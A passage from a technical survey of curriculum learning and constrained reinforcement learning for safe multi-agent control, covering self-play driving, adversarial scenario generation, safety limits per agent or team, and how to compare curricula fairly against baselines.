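| Hostile (λ = −1) | Rules | 41% | 59% | 0% | 0% |

In rule-based traffic, the student collided seven times as often as the rule-trained car, yet Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues conclude that the curriculum led to safer driving there. They argue that the rule-trained car exploits the test by waiting until every other vehicle has left the intersection. Waiting that long is poor driving, and it explains the 18 percent of episodes that ran out of time. But a late arrival is far less serious than a collision, and some of those cars might have crossed safely with more time. The curriculum made the student faster, at 2.2 metres per second instead of 1.35, but noticeably reduced collisions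 only in the helpful traffic.

The teacher's reward may explain why the student learned so little about safety from the harder levels. It multiplies a surrounding car's own driving reward, including the penalty for collisions, by 1 − K, which shrinks as the car approaches the student. If d is the distance between the cars' centres, two cars touching side by side are about 2 metres apart and K is 0.92. At λ = −1, the surrounding car's own driving then counts for less than 1 percent of its normal weight, so the car has little reason to avoid a crash except that a crash ends its own drive. If traffic will hit the student however it drives, the student has little reason to learn to drive carefully.

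### Encounters aimed at a weakness

Another approach starts from what the policy does wrong. *CurricuVLM*, by Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), trains one car on 400 recorded traffic scenes and turns some of them into dangerous encounters:

1. After a crash or other safety violation, a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, describes what happened.
2. After 20 such events, a language model looks for a pattern and names the directions the danger comes from: front, behind, left or right.
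3. A separate model, trained beforehand to predict traffic, proposes realistic paths for the vehicles nearby.
4. The method picks the path most likely to hit the car from one of the named directions, given how the car has been driving recently.

The language model's analysis can be long, but the scenario generator receives only the directions. Those directions still carry useful information. When Sheng and colleagues switched off the car's sensors on one side, the generated threats clustered on that side.

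The probability that an episode is dangerous at step t of T is

p(t) = min(κ · (t/T) · p_max, p_max),

where p_max is the cap and κ sets how quickly the probability reaches it. With κ = 2, it reaches the cap halfway through training. The encounters adapt to the car, but their share rises with the step counter whether or not the car is coping.

The table shows averages over three seeds on 100 held-out scenes. TD3 is the same learning algorithm trained without the dangerous encounters, and CLIC is an earlier curriculum that uses a learned collision predictor.

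| Method | Crashes, regular scenes | Crashes, dangerous scenes | Share of route covered, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 18.9% | 39.7% | 65.2% |
| CLIC | 15.1% | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| CurricuVLM | 16.0% | 25.1% | 73.4% |

The dangerous encounters clearly helped in the dangerous test, although the same method generated the encounters for both training and testing. The difference in crashes between CurricuVLM and CLIC is within the spread between seeds, so there is better evidence that CurricuVLM's car got further than that it crashed less. Removing the language model's analysis raised the crash rate in dangerous scenes to 32.6 percent. The "without curriculum" result is identical to plain TD3's, so this comparison removes the dangerous encounters altogether and does not test whether raising their share gradually helped.

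### Copies of the policy

In self-play, the other agents are current or past versions of the learner. *It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum for zero-sum games, in which the two sides' returns satisfy R_A = −R_B. In a symmetric game without draws, a player beats an exact copy of itself 50 percent of the time, however strong it becomes. Learnability is highest at that success rate, and no teacher is needed to maintain it.

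Driving and drone crossings differ from games with opposed interests because everyone benefits from avoiding a collision. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes have been in variants of such games. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that self-play still makes driving progressively harder, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. But more competent traffic can also make driving easier. If all four drones in the crossing learn to give way, near misses disappear, and each drone gets less practice with drones that don't give way.

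*Asymmetric* self-play doesn't require a task in which the agents have opposed interests. One agent reaches some state, a second has to reach it too, and the first earns a reward when the second fails. Because the first agent has already reached the state, the second agent's goal is achievable in principle. Du and colleagues note that the first agent can only set goals it can find, so early training wastes many episodes on trivial ones.

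Large driving systems keep self-play difficult by giving each driver different priorities. The best-known is Gigaflow, the simulator and training system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It trained a driving policy for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In their version, a driver who hits another vehicle at speed v loses

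C(1 + 0.1v),

where C is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each driver. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 loses 2 in a collision, the value of eight waypoints. A driver with C = 0.1 loses only 0.2, so hitting someone costs it less than missing a waypoint. The same network controls both drivers because it receives C as an input. This fills the roads with reckless drivers during training, and the designer can set C to its maximum for the finished policy.

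Gigaflow is a serious rival to designed curricula. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report the best results on three driving benchmarks and an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. According to Sisask and colleagues, that is more than 3 million kilometres, measured in traffic made up of copies of the policy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* puts human drivers in the United States at about 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, or as little as 24,800 in San Francisco. The simulated and human figures are not directly comparable, because simulated incidents and police-reported crashes are different kinds of events, and the human drivers were not driving among copies of themselves.

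It is also unclear how well the approach works at a smaller scale. On one benchmark in the CARLA simulator, Sisask and colleagues' two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The policy that scored 29 had trained on 57 years of driving, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues could simulate in under 90 minutes. Its network was also much smaller than Gigaflow's, and unlike Gigaflow it had not trained on CARLA's maps.

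Yet the policy's collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Much of the gap came from breaking traffic rules and failing to complete routes. The policy learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. It also had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. Training in traffic made up of copies of the same policy will not teach a rule that none of the copies has a reason to follow. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations and judged 14 percent dangerous.

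The benchmarks compare whole driving systems, so they do not show whether a designed curriculum would do better with the same simulator and computing budget. But *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that self-play produces many dangerous interactions that are extremely rare in human driving data.

### Choosing the opponent and the scenario together

How dangerous an opponent is can depend on the location. Suppose one intruding drone always climbs to avoid traffic and another always descends. Under a low ceiling, the climber causes conflicts with a regret of 0.4 and the descender causes none. Above tall buildings, the descender causes the conflicts, with the same regret, and the climber causes none. Each intruder and each location then has an average regret of 0.2. A teacher that scores intruders and locations separately will score them all equally, and half of the combinations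 it chooses will have nothing to learn from.

*MAESTRO* (2023) was the first unsupervised environment design method to choose opponents and scenarios together for two-player competitive games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how it works. The method keeps a population of opponents of varying skill, each with its own store of scenarios. It generates new scenarios and tests the learner in them against opponents from the population. Each opponent's store keeps the scenarios where the learner's estimated regret against that opponent is highest. If training reaches an equilibrium, the learner has the lowest possible worst-case regret over opponents and scenarios together.

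That guarantee covers two players with opposed interests, not four drones that share the goal of avoiding a collision. It also depends on estimating regret, with the problems that brings. The number of combinations of opponent policies and layouts also grows quickly as intruders are added. With 20 policies and 1,000 layouts, one intruder gives 20,000 combinations, and three intruders give 8 million if each can use any of the policies.

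### Too many dangerous encounters

Training on too much danger could teach a policy to expect it everywhere. Suppose 1 percent of real drivers refuse to give way, and these drivers never slow down as they approach an intersection. Another 10 percent of ordinary drivers also brake late but do give way. The probability that a car that has not yet slowed will refuse to give way is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9 percent.

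If the curriculum raises the share of such drivers to 30 percent, the probability in training becomes

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 81 percent.

A policy that learned this would stop for almost every late-braking car and might hold up traffic or surprise the drivers behind it.

CurricuVLM caps the share of dangerous encounters, which is one reply to this objection. Its car was not timid on average, since in regular scenes it drove at 9.5 metres per second, compared with 8.1 for plain TD3, and crashed slightly less often. But the same study also gives the objection some support. When the language model looked for patterns after every 10 unsafe events instead of 20, the car drove more cautiously and made less progress, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to overly frequent analysis. They do not compare different caps, so a safe share of dangerous encounters is still unknown.

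The student in the student-teacher study had the opposite problem. It drove faster and hit more cars. A distorted expectation could explain this too, because the student may have learned that other drivers would make room for it. At the easiest level, the car ahead cleared the student's path while the others stood still, and the student kept returning to easier levels throughout training. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because every version of the student trained with the helpful traffic.

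A designer could correct both kinds of distortion by ending with a stage on the target distribution, so that the policy relearns how often other drivers give way. But dangerous encounters then become rare again, and the policy may forget how to handle them.

### Unfamiliar partners

Policies that train together can learn conventions that outsiders do not share. One fleet of drones might learn to avoid head-on collisions by always turning right, and another by always turning left. When drones from different fleets meet head-on, both move to the same side and collide, a problem that neither fleet's own training would reveal.

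In the student-teacher results, the car trained in rule-based traffic had a 3 percent collision rate in that traffic, but 38 percent in traffic that had learned to help a different student, one that moved through intersections instead of waiting. Whether learned behaviour helps seems to depend on whether the partner acts like the one in training.

Sisask and colleagues saw a milder failure in CARLA, where the other cars were scripted rather than copies of the policy. When their car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both braked and then neither moved. These standoffs, along with cars that stopped in the middle of tight turns, blocked the policy in 17 percent of scenarios but would not show up in a collision count.

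Defenders of self-play reply that enough variety in training makes unfamiliar agents less of a problem. Gigaflow's policy, which was trained without human data, did better than any earlier system in recorded scenes with human drivers. That is good evidence, but drivers who replay their recorded paths cannot wait for the policy to move first, so these scenes cannot produce a standoff in which each side waits for the other.

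*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) includes a test in unfamiliar traffic where the other cars react, using a standard formula for following the car ahead. Policies trained by self-play on 10 maps collided in 46.6 percent of these tests. The rate fell to 10.1 percent with 1,000 maps and 7.6 percent with 50,000. Variety helps, but going from 1,000 to 50,000 maps removed only about a quarter of the collisions. The policy was at fault in about half of the remaining collisions.

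Another remedy is to keep the policy close to human behaviour during training. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards actions that a model of human driving considers likely, because policies that only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* objects that this requires a second model, and that a related method, which penalises departures from recorded human driving, stops self-play from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. In the human-data study, adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps cut the collision rate in the rule-based traffic from 34.6 to 22.4 percent. Adding three hours cut it only to 25.5 percent, and neither helped as much as increasing the number of maps to 1,000.

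A designer can also vary the other agents. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with its own way of moving and its own rewards, whereas all of Gigaflow's road users share one movement model. In the mixed drone races described earlier, the policies trained against a varied pool of opponents did best. Those races included unfamiliar opponents, but they were all trained policies too.

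A direct check is to repeat the training several times from different seeds and pair policies from separate runs. If F(i, j) is the failure rate when policies from runs i and j share the airspace, the cost of unfamiliarity is

average of F(i, j) over i ≠ j, minus average of F(i, i).

Five runs give ten mixed pairs. In the two-fleet example, F(i, i) is zero for each fleet, while F(i, j) is 100 percent in head-on encounters. Runs of the same method may settle on the same convention by chance, so the test should also include partners from other methods, and eventually human pilots or drivers who can react.

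## Keeping safety limits in the curriculum

None of the teachers described so far has to keep unsafe events below a limit. A designer can add a collision penalty to the reward, but the right size is hard to guess, as the fast and slow crossings in the first section showed. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets how much harm is tolerable, and the algorithm finds the penalty during training. Every curriculum experiment in this section trains a single agent, so the evidence applies to shared airspace only by analogy.

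### A limit and its price

The constrained problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ D,

where J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and D is the limit. If an episode costs 1 when it contains a collision and 0 otherwise, J_C(π) is the failure rate. If the cost counts collisions without discounting later ones, the failure rate can't be higher than J_C(π). A cost that measures time spent in a hazard is less informative, because one second in every episode has the same average as 100 seconds in one episode out of 100.

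The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The learner maximises

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − D),

and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − D)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the earlier example, the fast crossing earns 10 but collides in 1 percent of episodes, for an average of 9.9 before any penalty. The slow one earns 8 and never collides. With D set to 0.001, or one collision in 1,000 episodes, η = 5,000 and λ starting at zero, each update with the fast policy raises λ by 5,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 45. After five updates λ is 225 and the fast crossing is worth 9.9 − 225 × 0.01 = 7.65, so the learner switches to the slow one. λ then falls by 5 per update until it drops below 190, when the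 fast crossing becomes the better choice again for one update. From then on the learner uses the fast policy in one update out of ten. Its collision rate averages exactly 0.1 percent, but the final policy depends on when training stops.

A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the swings are a known problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes sharp cost spikes early in training and an oscillating multiplier, even when the limit is achievable. On *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks for single robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared the plain method with one that damps changes in λ. The damped version exceeded the limit by less on every task where either method exceeded it.

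A curriculum can also lower the collision penalty weight λ unintentionally. If training starts with two slow drones that never come near each other, no collisions occur and λ falls to or stays at zero. When the other two drones join, collisions are not penalized until λ rises again, which took five updates in the example. Keeping λ above some minimum during the easy stages would reduce this problem.

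### Counting violations during training

Researchers measure unsafe behaviour during training by constraint violation regret. It is unrelated to the regret that some teachers use to choose scenarios. Over L training episodes it is

Σₗ max(0, Cₗ − D),

where Cₗ is the expected cost of the policy at episode l, in the scenarios that the curriculum supplies at that point. Safe episodes never cancel earlier violations. In the crossing example, each episode with the fast policy adds 0.009 and each episode with the slow one adds nothing, so violation regret keeps growing even though the average cost meets the limit.

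Final results may not show such violations at all. In one CRAX task, a simulated humanoid has to walk without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods on this task. All four met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, one by more than 100% on average.

A low total can simply mean that the curriculum stayed on easy scenarios, or that the policy hardly moves.

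### Goals placed over hazards

A teacher that accounts only for reward can push the learner towards violating safety limits. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) show this in a maze in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal along the top. A hazard lies between them, and a longer route up the right-hand side avoids it. Each scenario sets the goal's position and how close the learner must get to it. Entering the hazard incurs a cost of 0.25, and the cost limit is zero.

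The first method tested was CURROT, a self-paced teacher that moves the goals towards the target distribution as long as the return stays high enough. The shortest way to move a goal from the bottom of the maze to the top is through the hazard, so CURROT put many intermediate goals there. The learner then had to enter the hazard or fail the task. CURROT's final policies were safe and successful in this maze, but only after many safety violations during training.

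The same problem arises in the four-drone crossing if the teacher shortens the trips by placing each destination halfway along its route. All four drones would then fly to the middle of the airspace, where their routes meet.

### Safe Curriculum Generation

The teacher that Koprulu and colleagues propose, Safe Curriculum Generation, adds a cost condition to CURROT. At each iteration it looks for the next distribution of scenarios q that solves

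minimise W(q, μ), subject to
J(π, x) ≥ ζ and J_C(π, x) ≤ D′ for every scenario x in q, and
W(q, q₊) ≤ ε.

Here μ is the target distribution, and q₊ describes scenarios where the policy has recently done well. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The return threshold ζ and the cost threshold D′ apply to each scenario separately, so a safe scenario cannot make up for a dangerous one. The learner's limit D applies only to the average. In the experiments, D was zero, while D′ was 0.25 in the maze and 1 in the other two environments.

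An untrained policy may not meet either threshold anywhere, so the teacher builds q₊ in three phases:

1. *Safety.* It stores scenarios whose cost is no higher than the median of those already in the store, and looks for new ones nearby, which tends to bring the median down. The phase ends when the median reaches D′.
2. *Performance.* It does the same with return, until the median return reaches ζ.
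3. *Approach to the target.* A scenario now has to meet both thresholds, and the teacher moves towards the target distribution.

In the maze, this produced early goals along the bottom and then up the safe right-hand side. The few goals inside the hazard had such a wide tolerance that the learner could reach them without entering it.

Koprulu and colleagues tested the method with ten seeds in the maze and five seeds in each of two robot simulations. In one simulation, a car drives to a goal; in the other, a robot pushes a box to a goal past hazards and a dead end. They compared the method with five other teachers: CURROT, SPDL, GoalGAN, and the ALP-GMM and Prioritized Level Replay methods described earlier. All the teachers trained the same constrained learner.

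Safe Curriculum Generation was the only method with zero median cost and the highest median success rate in all three environments. Where other methods matched it on both measures, it had the lowest violation regret. CURROT matched its final cost in every environment but had a lower success rate outside the maze. Direct training had one of the lowest violation regrets in the maze but did not learn the task reliably. Safe Curriculum Generation's final policies were safe and successful at every target goal tested, except for some goals just above the hazards in the car task.

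Two simpler ways of adding safety to CURROT, replacing the return condition with a cost condition and subtracting cost from reward, did less well. Both were sometimes as safe during training, but their success varied more between runs. When cost and reward are combined, a safe scenario with a low return can get the same score as a dangerous one with a high return.

The ablation in the box-pushing task suggests that the safety phase also matters after training. Without it, the median final cost was still zero, but several runs produced policies that were unsafe at test time. With five runs and a median of zero, "several" can only mean two. If two of the ten runs were going to be unsafe with or without the safety phase, both would fall in the group without it about 22 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. Skipping both the safety and performance phases was worse, producing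 the highest violation regret and a lower success rate. Skipping only the performance phase made little difference.

Making the teacher stricter by lowering D′ from 1 to 0.5 in the same task reduced violations during training in some runs, but several final policies had costs above zero. One possible reason is that the teacher withheld scenarios the learner needed to practise.

Koprulu and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee any bound on violations and that it depends on the initial scenarios. If those are unsafe, the teacher may need several iterations to find safe ones, and the learner violates the safety limit in the meantime.

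### Rescuing the learner

An older approach leaves the task unchanged and interrupts the learner when it gets into danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) give the teacher a set of interventions. Each consists of trigger states and a rule for moving the learner from them to a safe state. The curriculum is the order in which the teacher uses the interventions. The teacher improves this order by training a series of learners and comparing their final performance.

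The order of interventions matters because rescuing a student can teach it bad habits. In a grid world with dangerous lakes, a gentle intervention moved the student back one step. Students trained this way learned where the goal was but then stopped improving, because they relied on recoveries that would not be available later. A harsh intervention sent students back to the start, and they never explored far enough to find the goal. The best curriculum began with the gentle intervention and then switched to the harsh one.

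The method also discourages students from relying on rescue by limiting how often they may trigger it. Suppose a policy triggers a rescue in at most 2 percent of episodes and fails despite the teacher in at most 1 percent. Without the teacher, it fails in at most 3 percent, because it can fail only where it previously needed rescue or where rescue did not work.

The second test was a simulated moon landing. The narrow intervention kept the spacecraft inside a tight funnel above the landing pad, and the wide one allowed more room. The learned curriculum started with the narrow intervention and then switched to the wide one. The table shows averages over ten students.

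| Training | Successful landings | Failures at test time | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The curriculum prevented almost all crashes during training, but the finished policy crashed slightly more often than one trained without a teacher. With noisy sensors it crashed less often, at 10.5 percent compared with 11.8 percent, so there is no clear difference in final safety. The students that always had the narrow intervention failed least during training but crashed most often at test time.

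Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, object that this approach requires training many extra agents and treats only unrecoverable states as unsafe. The approach is also harder to use in shared airspace, because moving one drone out of danger can put it in another's path.

The method assumes that agents are no longer rescued after training. A designer can instead keep the protection during flight, as Guo and colleagues do with the fixed lower-level controller described in the first section. That controller kept safety rates above 96 percent even when a simple rule steered each agent towards its goal. But the agents often got stuck, so they still needed a learned policy to coordinate them.

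### Tightening the limit, loosening it, or leaving it alone

A curriculum can also change the limit itself. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) start with a loose limit and tighten it as the policy improves. Their constraint is stricter than a limit on average cost, because an episode earns a reward only if its own total cost stays within the limit. At each step, the teacher considers the limits at which the current policy still earns a set average reward (0.5 in the experiments) and chooses the one closest to the final limit.

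They illustrate the benefit with a tree of left and right turns, where only the path that always turns left meets the final limit. In a tree with H levels, a random policy finds that path once in 2ᴴ attempts on average. The curriculum starts with a looser limit that half of all paths meet, which teaches the first left turn, then tightens the limit to teach each later turn. The number of attempts then grows roughly as H³. With 12 levels, their formula gives about 2,750 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, while a random policy needs an average of 4,096 to find the path once. With 20 levels, the figures are about 12,400 and more than a million.

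The theorem guarantees less safety than one might expect from these numbers. It guarantees that the policy turns left at each level with probability at least 1 − 2/(H + 1). With 12 levels, that is about 85 percent per turn, so the policy might follow the safe path in only 13 percent of episodes. Tightening the limit gets learning started, but reaching a low failure rate takes many more attempts.

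Over ten runs in grid worlds with lava and a final limit of zero, gradually tightening the limit also beat applying the final limit from the start. Outside control, a language model trained with gradual tightening to solve maths problems in very short answers got 74 percent right within the limit, compared with 61 percent when the final limit applied throughout training.

Earlier papers have used this idea. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) allows extra cost early in training and removes the allowance later. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* lowers the limit smoothly from the policy's current cost to D, mainly to prevent the swings in λ.

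Starting with no limit is riskier. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies on reward alone for the first half of training, then switched to constrained methods for the second. In a task where a robot arm had to avoid hazards, all but one of the methods ended over the limit. The same approach helped in a walking task, because policies trained with the limit throughout had been more cautious than it required.

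In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) instead start with a strict limit and loosen it, on the theory that a policy quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions. They also include the remaining safety cost allowance in the learner's observations, so that the policy can become more careful as the allowance runs out. In a set of navigation tasks, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Across five seeds, this generally led to lower costs during training and similar returns compared with the same constrained algorithm at a fixed limit. However, learning took longer, and there was still an initial burst of violations.

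Whether it is better to start with a loose or a strict safety limit depends on where training takes place. In a simulator, a loose start makes sense if the policy would get almost no rewarded episodes under the final limit. On real drones, a strict start is safer, provided the task is still possible under that limit.

Toonen and Simão keep the limit fixed and change the hazards. Their robot starts in an open space and meets more of the final layout in each of seven tasks, always with a cost limit of 5. The static curriculum changes tasks at set times. The adaptive curriculum moves on after enough training rounds in which the robot completes an episode and its expected cost is below a set multiple of the limit. With the standard Lagrangian method on the three hardest tasks, the adaptive curriculum had the lowest violation regret, followed by the static one and then direct training. Both curricula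 gave slightly lower returns.

With the adaptive test, most agents trained with the Lagrangian method eventually reached the final task, but many trained with two other constrained algorithms never did. Those agents trained only on easier tasks, so their violation totals are not comparable with those of agents that reached the final task. Toonen and Simão did not vary the cost limit and leave that to future work.

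### One limit for the team or one for each agent

With several drones, the designer also has to decide whose cost the limit covers. Suppose the four drones in the crossing must stay out of a no-fly zone around a hospital, and the team may average at most 0.05 entries per drone per episode. Two very different teams meet this limit:

| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
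| Even team | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Uneven team | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A single multiplier for the team would not change in either case, because the average is exactly at the limit. If each drone had its own multiplier and its own limit of 0.05, with η = 100, drone 4's multiplier would rise by 100 × (0.17 − 0.05) = 12 per update. The other three would each fall by 4 per update, but not below zero.

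The two teams are almost equally bad for the hospital. If entries are independent and no drone enters twice, at least one drone enters in 18.5 percent of episodes with the even team and 19.5 percent with the uneven one. The company that operates drone 4 would see a much bigger difference. A limit per drone protects against one drone causing nearly all the harm, but the designer still needs a team limit to control how often any drone enters.

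Near misses are harder to assign to individual drones because each involves two. Even if drone 4 is in every near miss, it accounts for only half of the team's count. At the same average of 0.05, drone 4 would have 0.10 per episode and the others about 0.033 each. Drone 4 may be unable to lower its figure unless the others give way. The early formulation in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) gives each agent its own limits and bases each agent's cost only on the state and that agent's action. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each agent's cost depend on everyone's actions, which suits near misses better. But it reports safety as the sum over the team, which would be 0.20 for both teams in the table.

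Researchers disagree about whether safety limits are more naturally set for each agent or for the whole team. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) and *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) set limits for individual agents. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues that safety among cooperating agents is a property of the team, since a collision between two of them can affect everyone.

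A team limit does not specify which agent should change its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues keep the shared limit but divide each increase in cost according to how strongly each agent's action influenced it. If four agents' influences are in the ratio 6:2:1:1 and the team's cost rises by 1, the agents receive costs of 2.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which still average 1. The multiplier still depends on the undivided team cost. In the payload task, the method delivered the load without contact 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods. It requires a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the rest of the episode.

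Agents can also meet a safety limit because they have learned very little. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two or four agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot, which must not run too fast. After a million steps, one standard method met very tight limits on all three tasks and another met them on two, but both earned very low rewards there because the robots were barely moving. A curriculum that checked only whether agents met the limit would have moved these agents on to the next stage.

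There appears to be no multi-agent method from 2025 or 2026 that combines constrained reinforcement learning with a curriculum. Su and Aouf's collision ceiling comes closest, but it only decides when training moves on. A natural next step would be to extend Safe Curriculum Generation by requiring

J_C,i(π, x) ≤ D′ for every agent i and every scenario x,

along with a limit on the team's total. Nobody seems to have tested whether a teacher could find enough scenarios that satisfy all these conditions while every agent is still learning.

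Adding drones also makes a fixed team-wide safety limit stricter, because more pairs can come too close. Two drones form one pair, and four form six. If the team is allowed 0.2 near misses per episode, the average allowance per pair falls from 0.2 to 0.033 when the team grows from two drones to four. A designer who adds drones and lowers the limit in the same stage therefore makes the task harder in two ways.

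## Checking whether the curriculum beats training without one

If a policy trained with two drones and then four has fewer collisions than one trained with four throughout, the order of training is only one possible reason. The curriculum run may also have had more training, more careful tuning or an easier test. A fair comparison has to rule out these other explanations, and few studies of multi-agent control do. Su and Aouf's maze study, for example, includes no training run without the curriculum.

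### Equal experience, tuning and tests

The curriculum and direct training runs need the same total experience, including the curriculum's early stages. If the curriculum spends 10 million simulator steps on two drones and 10 million on four, direct training on four drones should get 20 million steps. The match is still inexact because every drone collects experience at every step. The curriculum yields 60 million drone-steps and direct training yields 80 million, so both totals are worth reporting.

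The steps a teacher uses to test the policy also count toward the training total, even if the policy learns nothing from them, because direct training could have used them for learning. A teacher that tests the policy in 5,000 scenarios of 200 steps each, ten times during training, uses another 10 million steps.

Comparing the two methods at an equal training budget shows only which is ahead at that budget. To find out whether the curriculum leads to a better final policy, the designer has to continue both runs until neither improves.

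The two runs should also use the same algorithm, network and reward, and the designer should try equally many settings for each, because tuning can matter as much as a curriculum. On CRAX, the set of safety tasks for single robots, Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting at a time, with three seeds each. In a task where the robot pushes a block to a goal, tightening the limit on how far one update may move the policy raised the rewards of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 82, while safety costs stayed close to their limit. A designer who tuned only the curriculum run could mistake a gain of that size for the effect of the curriculum.

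Researchers in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, faced this problem earlier. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers, showing the pictures in easy-first, hard-first or random order and trying 180 schedules for adding pictures to the training set. Many of these combinations beat the average of 540 ordinary training runs. But the best of 180 equally good settings will score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Wu and colleagues therefore split the 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group for comparison, so that ordinary training had as many chances as the curricula. No schedule or order was significantly better than the best group.

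Easy-first order helped when training was cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and when some labels were deliberately scrambled. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) found that a curriculum's advantage could disappear after a change in learning rate or batch size, and that training without a curriculum did as well or better in every properly tuned setting.

These results do not carry over directly to drones, because a drone's experience depends on its policy, while an image classifier is trained on the same pictures whatever it has learned. Drones that always jam at the entrance to a crossing never practice the rest of it, however long they train.

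Finally, every policy should be tested on the same fresh episodes from the target distribution, with unsafe events counted separately from reward. The choice of test episodes can change which training method looks best. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained language models on logic problems by reinforcement learning. Easy-to-hard training favoured the hard problems and hard-to-easy training favoured the easy ones, but neither matched uniform mixing overall. Similarly, a drone curriculum tested only on crowded crossings could look better than random mixing and still do worse in the light traffic that makes up most flights.

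### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What the policy trains on | Explanation it rules out if the curriculum wins |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | The target distribution throughout | The easier stages added nothing |
| Domain randomisation | Random scenarios from a wide range | Variety alone was enough |
| Shuffled order | The curriculum's own scenarios, in random order | The choice of scenarios mattered, but their order did not |
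| Reversed order | The same scenarios, hardest first | Any gradual change would have worked |

An automatic teacher has no fixed order to shuffle, but the designer can save the scenarios it chose and train a new policy on them in random order. Training another new policy on them in the order the teacher chose tests whether the teacher's adjustments to the original learner mattered.

Shuffling the order is the most direct test of whether sequencing matters. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compared an easy-to-hard path with a constant mix that gave the same total exposure to each difficulty. The constant mix did not match the easy-to-hard path's gains on the hardest examples. Hard-to-easy training was often harmful, and easy-to-hard training beat it on the hardest level in 92 of 99 conditions.

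However, hard-to-easy training ends on easy examples, so a learner may have mastered the hard ones and then forgotten them. The results on the logic problems fit this explanation, since each order led to better performance on the problems that came last. Giving every version the same final stage on the target distribution would show how much of the difference comes from forgetting.

Beating the reversed order is weak evidence that a curriculum helps. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) divides a game level into six segments and rearranges them. A single agent won 94.7 percent of the time with the original order, 48.5 percent with the reverse, and 89.0 percent on average with ten random orders. The original order therefore beat the reverse by 46 percentage points but the random orders by only about 6. Each arrangement also seems to have served as its own test level, so the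 win rates come from different tests.

The reversed order can also expose a badly tuned baseline. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) analyzes a simple network mathematically and finds many cases where easy-first and hard-first training both help, but hard-first training does best in this model only when the training settings are poorly chosen. If a reversed curriculum beats direct training in the drone crossing, the designer should probably retune the direct run before drawing conclusions.

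Sometimes the choice of scenarios matters more than their order. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compared a generated curriculum of six environments with random sequences of six. The curriculum reached 100 percent success in the final environment at every training budget. With the shorter budget, random sequences reached 10 percent, or 13 percent when sorted by difficulty. The random sequences also contained different environments from the curriculum, so using six each time does not isolate the effect of order, although the paper argues that it does. Sorting the random sequences hardly helped, so most of the curriculum's advantage probably came from its choice of environments.

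### Why direct training can fail

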